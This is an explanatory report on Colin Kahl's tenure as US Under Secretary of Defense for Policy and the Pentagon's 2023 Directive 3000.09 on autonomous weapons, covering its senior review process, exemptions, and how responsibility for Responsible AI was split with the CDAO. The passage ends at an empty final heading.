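# Colin Kahl and Pentagon policy on AI and autonomous weapons, 2021 to 2023

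## What power over military AI did Kahl's job give him?

Colin Kahl is an American political scientist who served as US Under Secretary of Defense for Policy from 28 April 2021 to 17 July 2023. In that post he was the Defense Department's senior civilian adviser on defence policy. He had earlier worked on Middle East policy at the Pentagon and advised Joe Biden on national security when Biden was vice president. Since January 2026 he has directed Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies.

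During Kahl's time in office, the department reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, including weapons that can pick their own targets. It also published a strategy for responsible AI and set up a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to speed the technology's adoption. Kahl's staff wrote the directive, but he lacked the authority to sign it. The strategy and the CDAO were outside his command, and he ran no programme that built or bought AI. He had less direct influence through helping to shape the wording of policy and the planning guidance for the budget, and he could stop certain weapons from going ahead.

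### The post and its charter

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the policy office, Congress created Kahl's post in 1978 and first set its specific duties in law in 1986, as part of an effort to strengthen civilian authority over the military. The under secretary's organisation leads the writing of the National Defense Strategy, the department's main statement of priorities. It also produces the yearly Defense Planning Guidance, which gives the armed services more specific direction on their budgets, and reviews war plans. When Kahl came before the Senate in March 2021, Defense News reported in *What the Pentagon’s top policy nominee thinks about nukes* that people often describe the post as the third most powerful civilian job in the department.

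When Kahl took office, the charter for his job was the Department of Defense's *Under Secretary of Defense for Policy* (2020). It lists 55 lettered duties, ranging from nuclear posture to the search for the remains of missing service members. The duties cover space and cyberspace but don't mention artificial intelligence.

Kahl's authority over military AI therefore came from broader entries. He set policy for adjusting military capabilities to fit strategy, and he led long-range planning on emerging security issues. He also set the department's positions in arms control talks and its policy on transfers of defence technology abroad. Another clause let him establish new organisations under his control, with resources from the Secretary of Defense. The office he later created for AI and other new technologies fits that clause.

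AI barely came up when the Senate considered Kahl's nomination, at least in Defense News's account. Senators pressed him on Iran and nuclear missiles. His closest reference to AI was a written remark that the next defence strategy should take in "the evolving technology landscape". He was more specific about staffing, writing that he would seek more permanent staff for the policy organisation if a review showed the need. The organisation had shrunk by a quarter over the previous decade because Congress had ordered staff cuts.

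### What a directive is

A Defense Department directive is an internal order that sets policy, delegates authority or assigns duties. Under *DoDI 5025.01* (2016), the rulebook for such documents in Kahl's time, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary could sign one, except for reissued charters for an under secretary's own subordinates. Kahl could sign a different kind of document, an instruction, to set policy within his assigned field. But the rulebook reserved directives for matters such as assigning new functions to different parts of the department, and a policy on autonomous weapons has to assign many, including to testers, lawyers, commanders and several under secretaries. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary, therefore signed the 2023 directive.

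A directive of this kind binds every part of the department, including the armed services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and the defence agencies. Under the current rulebook, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), any direction to the public or to other government agencies has to go into the Code of Federal Regulations instead. (The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).) A Pentagon directive does not bind the CIA, for instance, and it affects a weapons maker only through its dealings with the department. Because a directive is not a statute, a later Secretary or Deputy Secretary can replace it by signing a new one.

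Under the older rulebook, a directive's drafter shared control over the text with others, which affects how much credit or blame Kahl deserves. A new or reissued directive went through five stages, scheduled to take at least 126 working days. Other parts of the department could comment on the draft or formally object to it, and lawyers had to clear the text before it was signed.

The rulebook also made directives due for cancellation on their tenth anniversary unless someone approved an extension. The first version of Directive 3000.09 was dated 21 November 2012, so this deadline fell in Kahl's second year, and anyone in his job would have had to deal with it. The new version followed two months after the deadline.

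### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". For example, once the crew switch a ship's defensive gun to automatic mode, it detects incoming missiles and fires at them by itself.

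A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023), a campaigning organisation critical of the directive, gives the example of a remotely operated armed drone, whose crew decides what it will strike.

A weapon can be highly automated and still count as semi-autonomous. A homing missile may steer itself after launch, provided the operator chose the target and followed procedures that make it likely the missile's seeker will find nothing else. The operator may also choose a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a group. A weapon programmed to attack any tank of that model would be autonomous, because it would be choosing its own targets.

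Much of the public discussion uses the image of a loop instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on lethal autonomous weapons describes the human as "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones, and "on the loop" for supervised ones, where the human can watch the weapon and halt an attack. The image can be slightly misleading. The directive still defines a supervised weapon as autonomous because it can fire without further human input.

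### Who held which power

The 2023 directive divides authority over autonomous weapons among several officials. Some of these weapons need extra approval from three of them before formal development and again before fielding.

| Official | Main powers |
|---|---|
| Deputy Secretary (Hicks) | Signs directives; can waive the extra approval in cases of urgent military need |
| Under Secretary for Policy (Kahl) | Oversees policy; receives requests for approval; approves before development and before fielding |
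| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Oversees research priorities and standards for testing during development; approves before development |
| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | Builds the directive's checks into the department's buying rules; approves before fielding |
| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Approves before development and before fielding |
| Head of the CDAO | Monitors AI in weapons; issues guidance on testing it |
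| Heads of the armed services | Design, develop and test the weapons; train the operators |

All three approvers have to agree, so the Under Secretary for Policy has a veto, and only that official and the vice chairman have one at both stages. The veto is strong but covers little of military AI. Purely semi-autonomous weapons don't need the extra approval, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover cyber weapons or unarmed drones. Much of the department's AI is not used in weapons at all. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who ran AI policy on Kahl's staff, made this last point at a think-tank event in January 2024, published as CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). His example was an Army effort to have AI gather the files that promotion boards read, which didn't need the under secretary's approval under the directive.

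Horowitz's account suggests that Kahl had a large say over what the department used military AI for in general, but rather little over the software itself. Horowitz described the CDAO as the lead on "actually doing AI" in the department, which meant getting it into use and joining up the work of different services. Kahl's policy organisation led on what the department wanted AI for, how that fitted the defence strategy, and how it related to the work of the rest of the government. The two organisations worked side by side on many policy questions, Horowitz added.

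### The Emerging Capabilities Policy Office

When Kahl took over, no office in his organisation was clearly responsible for AI policy, so he created the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. According to Horowitz's account at CSIS, Kahl wanted to bring together policy work on AI and autonomy, directed energy (weapons such as lasers), biotechnology and hypersonics (very fast missiles that can manoeuvre).

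The reasoning was that the Pentagon had focused on speeding up the development of new technology and its delivery to troops, while policy sometimes lagged. Garamone (2022), in *Emerging Capabilities Policy Office to Speed Policy Considerations of New Technologies*, an article for the department's own news service, presented the office as Kahl's attempt to get ahead of the problem. Horowitz told Garamone he wanted to avoid having engineers develop technology in one place while strategists wrote strategy in another.

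Horowitz, previously a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, became the office's first director in April 2022. His best-known idea, which suited the job, was "adoption capacity", the ability of armed forces to put new technologies and tactics to use. He had written about it in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He reported to Kahl through Mara Karlin, the assistant secretary for strategy, plans and capabilities.

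The office's staff were to incorporate new technologies into strategy, planning guidance and the budget review, and to work on them with allies. They also had to consider whether such weapons might upset the strategic balance between major powers. Horowitz told Garamone that the office would manage policy on weapons that the department had decided needed "some additional level of scrutiny", and would advise Kahl on other new technologies. Under the 2023 directive, a service seeking approval for an autonomous weapon sends its request to the Under Secretary for Policy, for the attention of the office's director.

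Horowitz's stated top priority, however, was to integrate emerging technologies, especially AI, better into the department's work, so the office was not a regulator. "The US needs to act with responsible speed," he told a conference in May 2022, as Breaking Defense reported in *‘Responsible speed’* (2022). He thought ethical and strategic questions mattered, but said "we just can't let that stop us from being faster". Inside Defense, covering the same talk, reported that he also insisted on enough safety work and testing, particularly for AI.

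So one office was responsible for both speeding adoption and managing the paperwork for the weapons that most needed further review. The two tasks can be compatible, since commanders have little use for a weapon they cannot trust. But the arrangement gave the director no institutional independence from the push for speed. Any check had to come from the other two approvers, the lawyers and the testers, or from Kahl himself.

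### The merger with force development

In July 2023 the department combined Horowitz's office with the force development office, the part of the policy organisation that handles planning guidance and the budget. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia* describes Horowitz as the first person to hold the new post of deputy assistant secretary for force development and emerging capabilities. *Michael Horowitz Named DOD Deputy Assistant Secretary for Force Development* (Thropp, 2023) reported the appointment on 14 July, three days before Kahl left.

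The policy organisation influences Pentagon spending by writing planning guidance early in the budget cycle and then arguing for changes when officials review the services' proposals. After July 2023, because of the merger, the people who worked on AI policy belonged to the office that did this work. The Pentagon had requested $130.1 billion for research, development and testing for fiscal year 2023, its largest such request up to then, according to Breaking Defense. Horowitz told CSIS that his staff had come to see their work as largely a question of how the future force could absorb new technologies safely, and that the merger took those technologies out of a "niche area".

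Even if the merger gave AI and autonomy better access to the budget, they may have lost some of the attention they had when one office dealt with little else. The merged office's mission statement, in the Department of Defense's *Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Force Development and Emerging Capabilities*, has four items: planning guidance, the budget cycle, risk assessments, and requirements and acquisition. None of them mentions AI, autonomy or the review of weapons. Horowitz ran both offices, so his account is good evidence of what the merger was for, but it is weaker evidence of how it turned out.

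### Kahl's decisions and his office's

The merger also shows how hard it is to tell Kahl's decisions from those of the people around him. Horowitz named Kahl as the creator of the original office, but said only that "a decision was made" about the merger. Kahl was still in office and may well have made that decision, but Karlin or Hicks could have been the main person pushing for it.

Kahl's personal contribution to Directive 3000.09 is also hard to determine. The cover page shows that the directive originated in his office, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, and that Hicks approved it. It doesn't show which sentences Kahl asked for, changed or never read, and some of the wording may have come from outside his organisation during the long round of comments. His influence on the Defense Planning Guidance is even harder to judge because the document is secret, so outsiders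 cannot read whatever his staff put into it about AI.

The public documents therefore show much more about Kahl's office than about Kahl himself. A text from the policy organisation is evidence of a position he was responsible for as its head. Showing that he personally argued for that position requires further evidence, such as his own words at the time or testimony from someone who worked with him. Horowitz provides such evidence about the founding of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office.

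## What did the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons require?

Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to design weapons with autonomous functions so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and to test them under realistic conditions. It does not ban any type of weapon. Many of the 2023 changes concerned the senior review, an extra approval that some autonomous weapons need. These changes covered which weapons must go through the review, what the officials check and how a service applies.

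### Why the department reopened the policy

The Department of Defense updated its directive when it did because of the ten-year limit on directives. The original, which Ashton Carter signed as Deputy Secretary, was due to expire in November 2022. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, noted that Human Rights Watch had called the 2012 policy a "moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, although the time limit was routine.

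Horowitz gave reporters the same explanation in January 2023. "The release here was driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy," he said, according to Breaking Defense. After returning to academia, he gave fuller reasons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025). He wrote that advocacy groups seemed to imagine the Pentagon "stockpiling killer robots in the basement", while many people in the Pentagon thought the directive prohibited autonomous weapons. He also pointed to advances in AI and to the war in Ukraine, where jamming disrupts remotely piloted drones and so makes autonomy more useful. The deadline explains the timing, and the confusion and new technology help explain why the department didn't simply extend the old text.

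The department had also reorganised since 2012, splitting the post of under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics into separate posts for research and acquisition. Before the rewrite, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 text still gave duties to the old post.

### What the directive covers

The directive applies to armed systems from design through to use in combat, whether the force they apply is lethal or not. It leaves out:

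- cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms, such as surveillance drones
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire
- autonomous systems that aren't weapons

The 2023 directive, like the 2012 version, left out cyber systems. Horowitz told reporters that other policies already governed these systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*.

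The directive also does not restrict research, prototypes or early experiments. Senior review starts only when a weapon is about to enter formal development. For the largest programmes, this decision point is called Milestone B. Breaking Defense reported that in early 2023 even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes, such as the Air Force's drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, had not reached that point.

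Weapons that are exempt from senior review still have to meet the directive's general rules. A weapon must work against an enemy who adapts to it. It must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its displays easily and have a clear way to turn its functions on and off.

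The directive doesn't define an "appropriate" level of human judgment. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the word "a flexible term", because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Horowitz wrote that the phrase "human in the loop" was left out of the directive on purpose. He gave the example of a future air-to-air missile that a pilot fires after a commander has authorised the use of force. The missile then finds its target with image-recognition software, and nobody can call it back. In his view the commander and the pilot have supplied the human judgment, although neither approved the particular aircraft it hits.

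### The senior review, step by step

A service that wants to develop an autonomous weapon sends its request to the Under Secretary for Policy. Before formal development begins, the request needs approval from that under secretary, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. When the weapon is ready for operational use, the service applies again, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering as one of the three approvers.

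The approvers have seven points to verify at each stage, which the table arranges by subject.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate judgment in the way the military plans to use the weapon | Equipment, training and doctrine have been shown to allow it, and to allow lawful use |
| Time and area | The weapon keeps to the limits commanders intend, or stops or asks for input | No separate check |
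| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate check |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Protections are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Training | No separate check | Operators and commanders have and use adequate training and doctrine |
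| Displays and controls | No separate check | Trained operators can readily understand them |
| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles and Responsible AI Pathway | Its use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

A service can pass the earlier stage largely on a design and a set of plans, but before fielding the weapon it needs evidence that the weapon and its operators perform as promised. The requirements for fielding don't separately list the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, which seems odd for a weapon that chooses what to attack. The general testing rules should still address much of that risk, since they are meant in part to prevent attacks on unintended targets.

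Applying the directive's rules takes judgment, even though most of them were not new and Horowitz called the review "a simple checklist, based on rules that already exist". For example, the directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for failures to be reduced to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and specifies that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. The research under secretary is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without such thresholds, Kahl and the other approvers would have had to decide for themselves how much risk was acceptable.

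An approval covers the weapon as the officials reviewed it. A later version needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy countermeasures it faces, differ substantially and take it beyond that approval.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or overwhelming attacks. They may target only "materiel", the military's word for equipment.
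- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against materiel, such as some kinds of jamming.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles may be the widest of these in practice. It lacks the condition that the weapon must be responding to a sudden or overwhelming attack, as Paul Scharre observed in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), his annotation of the directive for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Scharre had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that a robot dog carrying supplies could therefore have an autonomous cannon for self-defence without senior approval. He said it could fight enemy tanks if it wandered near them, even though tanks usually have people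 inside.

A service cannot assume that its weapon is exempt. The acquisition under secretary must ensure that the department's buying rules require a written record of the decision, once before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compared this to adding a checkbox that the 2012 policy lacked.

The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four approving officials can request a waiver, so Kahl could have requested one on his own but could not have granted it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

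### Three weapons and the flow chart

The directive includes a one-page flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. The first question is whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or whether it is intended only for semi-autonomous use. The rest cover the other exemptions, and a weapon that fits none of them requires senior review.

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose a service wants one that can search a valley and destroy any tank of a given model, and no earlier approval covers it. The operator hasn't selected an individual tank, so the munition could count as semi-autonomous only if the model were a "specific target group". The directive defines such a group as "a discrete group of potential targets" and expressly rules out "a particular model of tank or aircraft". The munition therefore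 selects its own targets, which makes it autonomous. It also uses lethal force and isn't defending anything, so none of the other exemptions applies and it needs senior review.

If an operator instead selects one formation of enemy tanks and sends the same munition to attack it, the munition is semi-autonomous. The definition lists "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group. The munition can rank the tanks and time its strike, but a person has decided which tanks it may attack. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations likewise excludes from the autonomous category a loitering munition that waits to strike a target a person has chosen.

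An operator who selects a formation has judged that those particular tanks are proper targets. Selecting a model of tank involves no such judgment about any individual tank, including one that friendly troops have captured or that is parked beside a hospital.

However, the munition needs review if it also has a mode that searches for any tank of that model, even if the service expects to use it mainly against chosen formations. If it entered service as a semi-autonomous weapon, commanders need specific approval before using it for this wider search.

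The definition also does not settle one hard case. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected.

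The flow chart exempts a ship-defence gun on different grounds. Horowitz's example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has used since 1980. If too many missiles approach at once for a person to handle, the operator can switch it to automatic mode. The gun is then autonomous, so it doesn't qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption. It is exempt at the next question because an operator supervises it, it shoots at missiles, and it protects a crewed ship from a saturation attack.

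### Kahl's duties and the working group

The directive gives the Under Secretary for Policy five duties. The holder of the post:

1. oversees policy on developing and using autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons;
2. receives requests for senior review and takes part in deciding them;
3. issues guidance on carrying out the directive and keeps it up to date;
4. approves the department's position on selling or transferring such weapons abroad;
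5. supervises the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group and assigns its chair.

Kahl's post already had the oversight and export duties and a vote in the review in 2012. The 2023 directive added the job of receiving requests, the power to issue guidance and the working group, so a service that wanted approval would now start with Kahl's organisation. Scharre noted that under the 2012 policy it wasn't clear where a service should go to begin a review, or even to ask whether it needed one.

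The working group's members come from the offices of the three under secretaries involved in the reviews, the department's chief lawyer, the CDAO, the office that oversees operational testing, and the Joint Staff. All must be government employees or serving members of the military. The group supports the approvers during a review. A service can also ask it whether a weapon needs review and what problems might come up, but the directive doesn't require it to.

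Kahl supervised the group, approved its charter and assigned someone to chair it, but the directive did not make him the chair. Task & Purpose's news report on the directive, *In first update in a decade*, overstated his role by describing the group as "run by" him. The group could not approve or reject a weapon. Horowitz told DefenseScoop that its job was to "put the paper package together" for the senior officials who made the decision.

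### What changed from 2012

The 2023 directive kept the basic structure of the earlier policy, including the definition of an autonomous weapon, the standard of human judgment and the two-stage review. Horowitz described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", and Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, also reported for the department that the core was unchanged. But several of the detailed changes affect which weapons need approval and the requirements for getting it.

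| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers | Policy and acquisition under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at both stages | Vice Chairman replaces Chairman; research and acquisition under secretaries take one stage each | Mainly organisational |
| Exemptions | Three | Four, with wider scope for defensive weapons | Substantive, looser |
| Waiver | The three approvers request it; it cannot cover the legal review | Any one of four officials can request it; no exception for the legal review | Substantive, looser |
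| Modified weapons | No detailed rule on when a new review is needed | New review after substantial changes beyond the earlier approval | Substantive, stricter |
| Limits on attacks | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions | Substantive, stricter |
| AI | No specific rules | Department's AI principles and Responsible AI Pathway apply | Substantive, stricter |
| Specific target group | No definition | Defined, with examples | Clarification |
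| Working group | None | Advises services and supports approvers | New procedure |

The directive also loosened the rule on networked defence. Scharre reads the 2012 exemption as requiring people to be in the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version lets a weapon defend a base from somewhere else, under remote supervision. Breaking Defense pointed out that such a weapon could still fire if the network failed and its supervisor could no longer see what was happening. That might save a base whose communications the enemy had jammed, but it could also kill people if the weapon fired in error.

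The Department of Defense's 2012 directive did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 directive drops that exception, so the Deputy Secretary can waive the legal review that senior approval otherwise requires. The change may matter less than it appears, because a separate clause that the waiver doesn't cover still requires the services to have lawyers review any such weapon they buy or modify.

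Scharre took the new limit on area to mean that the department cannot field weapons "unbounded in time and geography". The text supports this reading but sets no maximum. The limits have to match what commanders and operators intend, so a commander could still choose a very large area.

The 2023 directive also dropped a 2012 rule that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform had to be designed so that it would not start choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. A drone intended to choose targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode and so would normally need senior review. The older rule was more explicit, though, because it specified what the weapon must not do when the link failed.

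The 2023 directive also softened some of the wording. The 2012 policy said that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the 2023 version asks for "sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre called this a softer requirement, and Human Rights Watch objected to it. The new wording arguably describes more accurately what testing can achieve, but it also gives approvers more room to accept a weapon whose behaviour remains partly uncertain.

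Human Rights Watch also criticised a new definition of "unintended engagement", the kind of accident the directive is meant to prevent. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators had not meant to target, whereas the new one covers force "against" them. The organisation feared that this would exclude incidental harm to civilians. A Pentagon official told it that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The worry seems overstated, because both versions explicitly include unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

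The most politically sensitive edit removed the word "control". The older text repeatedly listed "loss of control of the system" as a danger, sometimes specifying loss of control to unauthorised parties. The new text refers instead to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". Campaigners want a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" over weapons, a phrase the United States has long opposed. The Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch that the department had removed "control" for technical accuracy, and because people kept asking how it differed from "judgment".

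The edit narrowed the language, since operators can lose control of a weapon without any outsider interfering. The directive's broad definition of failure, which includes malfunctions and software errors, still covers much of that risk. The word "control" also still appears in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which requires "operator control" over the decision to select targets.

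## What part did Kahl's office play in the Responsible AI strategy and the new AI office?

Kahl's office had a supporting role in the Responsible AI strategy, and Kahl did not run the CDAO. Deputy Secretary Hicks signed the strategy and set up the CDAO to report to her. Kahl's staff dealt mainly with AI's place in defence strategy and in talks with allies. They also wrote the Responsible AI strategy into Directive 3000.09, which gave the strategy more force over some weapons than over most of the department's AI.

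### The five principles

The strategy rests on five ethical principles that Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, adopted in February 2020, more than a year before Kahl took office:

- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for the AI they build and use.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the staff involved understand the technology and can examine its data, design and documentation.
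- **Reliable:** each system has clearly defined uses, and testers check that it is safe and effective for them throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it.

Suppose a military service is building software that picks out tanks in drone footage. To make it traceable, the developers would keep records of the images they trained it on. To show it was reliable, testers would try it in snow if the service meant to use it there. For it to be governable, an operator would need a way to shut it off if it started marking buses as tanks. But the principles don't set a maximum error rate or assign any of this work to a particular office.

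### How the Pathway turned principles into tasks

On 26 May 2021, four weeks after Kahl took up his post, Hicks issued a memo that reaffirmed the principles and set six priorities, which the department calls tenets. The department's Responsible AI Working Council then prepared the plan for carrying them out, the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022). CDAO announced on 22 June 2022 that Hicks had signed it, in *Department’s Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022).

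| Tenet | Aim |
|---|---|
| Governance | Oversight and accountability, both across the department and within each part of it |
| Warfighter trust | Training, testing and monitoring that give troops good reason to trust a system |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Tools and rules for managing risk from design through to use |
| Requirements validation | Responsible AI built into the formal statements of what a new system must do |
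| Responsible AI ecosystem | Cooperation with allies, industry, universities and other agencies |
| Workforce | Recruitment and training of people who can do the work |

Under these headings the Pathway assigns 64 "lines of effort", or tasks, to particular offices, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The CDAO provides guidance and policy for the whole department. The armed services and defence agencies carry out many of the tasks and have to find the staff and resources themselves. One of the first tasks they completed was to appoint people to lead their Responsible AI work.

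The Pathway was also meant to speed up the use of AI. It argues that clear rules remove "uncertainty and hesitancy" and so let the department "move faster". Horowitz made a similar argument for "responsible speed" when he ran AI policy on Kahl's staff.

### How Hicks formed the CDAO

Hicks created the CDAO in a memo of 8 December 2021, and it opened on 1 February 2022. She set out its powers in a second memo, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). The new office brought together four existing bodies:

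- the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the department's AI hub since 2018, which the CDAO replaced
- the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists
- the staff of the Chief Data Officer
- the office behind Advana, a data analytics platform that the department's comptroller had run

The merger was not quite complete because a 2019 law required the Chief Data Officer to report through the department's Chief Information Officer. Hicks could move the Chief Data Officer's staff to the CDAO, but she could not change who the officer reported to. She told the CDAO to draft a proposal for Congress to change the requirement.

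John Sherman, the Chief Information Officer, initially led the CDAO as acting head. Craig Martell, a machine-learning specialist from the ride-hailing company Lyft, became its first permanent chief later in 2022. The head of the CDAO reported to Hicks and through her to the Secretary. He and Kahl were both "principal staff assistants", and neither worked for the other. When a U.S. House committee later asked why the department had made so little progress on AI and other technology policies, its witnesses included Martell and Sherman.

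Hicks wanted a draft of a permanent charter for the CDAO by 1 June 2022. In a November 2024 evaluation of how the CDAO governs and buys AI, the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the charter and the department's AI policy were both still drafts two years after that deadline, which left the CDAO's role unclear. The charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), took effect on 18 November 2024, sixteen months after Kahl left. Hicks's memos were therefore the basis for dividing work between Kahl's organisation and the CDAO while he was in office.

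### What Hicks assigned to Kahl

The Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022) was the memo that dealt most directly with this division. Hicks issued it the day the CDAO opened.

| Work | Who led it |
|---|---|
| Advice on how AI affects the security environment, as part of defence strategy | Under Secretary for Policy |
| Technology policy in the policy organisation's existing talks with other countries, and in meetings with other US agencies | Under Secretary for Policy, with technical support from the CDAO and others |
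| International work on AI readiness, data sharing and the adoption of AI | CDAO |
| Responsible AI policy, and policy on showing that AI works as it should | CDAO, with the research under secretary and the office for operational testing |
| AI policy from basic research to advanced prototypes | Research under secretary, in coordination with the CDAO |
| Adoption of AI from operational prototypes to use in the field | CDAO, in coordination with the research and acquisition under secretaries |

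The memo names two offices that the CDAO should work with on Responsible AI policy, and Kahl's isn't one of them. His staff could still contribute, but the omission is fairly strong evidence that Hicks didn't regard the subject as primarily theirs. The Pathway tenet closest to Kahl's assigned work was the one on the wider "ecosystem", because it includes cooperation with allies.

Even there, the two organisations' roles overlapped, because the memo gave both a lead in dealings with other countries. Either could plausibly have claimed responsibility for talks with an ally about sharing data to train military AI, for instance. The 2024 charter kept the CDAO's international role but required it to coordinate with the Under Secretary for Policy.

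The memo fits well with Horowitz's account at CSIS, in which the CDAO led on how to adopt AI and the policy organisation led on what it was for. His example of the policy side's work was Replicator, which dates from just after Kahl's departure. Replicator was Hicks's initiative to field thousands of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, led it. The policy staff's job was to make sure that the chosen systems suited a defence strategy focused on China, and to help identify the most important capabilities through the budget and planning process.

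But Horowitz was speaking publicly about colleagues, and the Inspector General's finding suggests that the CDAO's responsibilities were less settled than he implied.

### Where the two offices met

The CDAO and Kahl's organisation both had duties under Directive 3000.09, and the CDAO had a seat on the working group that Kahl supervised.

The directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the five principles and the Pathway. In the senior review, the approvers check before formal development that there are plans to achieve this, and check before fielding that the weapon's use will be consistent with them. Kahl could therefore have refused to approve a weapon because its developers had no credible plan for following a strategy that he didn't control.

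The Responsible AI tenets are less binding for most other military AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that the tenets came from a memo and were "not a department instruction", though the department had signalled that people should follow them (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Kahl's office wrote the Pathway into a directive, which made it a condition of approval for a small class of weapons. This was probably his organisation's most concrete contribution to Responsible AI.

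The condition's practical requirements are less clear. Many of the Pathway's tasks, such as appointing a Responsible AI lead, apply to offices rather than weapons, so the approvers would need more specific tests. Under the directive, they would look largely to the CDAO for guidance on testing AI. The value of this part of the review therefore depends on whether the CDAO has the staff to produce good guidance.

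### The CDAO's move

The CDAO no longer reports to the Deputy Secretary, who placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering on 14 August 2025, effective immediately. The CDAO said the move was meant to "accelerate Department-wide AI transformation". GAO's report still placed it there in October 2026.

The move lowered the CDAO's formal standing. Hicks's 2021 memo had been meant to create an "empowered" chief and reflected the higher priority the department was giving the work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The 2024 charter had gone further by having the CDAO report directly to the Secretary.

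Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reported that some analysts had warned the change could bury the department's AI work. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, told the outlet that the change had let the office move "much more quickly". Both could be right, since an office can deliver software faster and still have less influence over the rest of the department.

The move also affects the senior review. The research under secretary, who has a vote before formal development, now supervises the CDAO, which monitors AI in weapons. If the CDAO has doubts about a weapon, it would have to raise them with the under secretary, who may want the weapon to go ahead. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs remain outside that chain of command.

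### What GAO found in 2026

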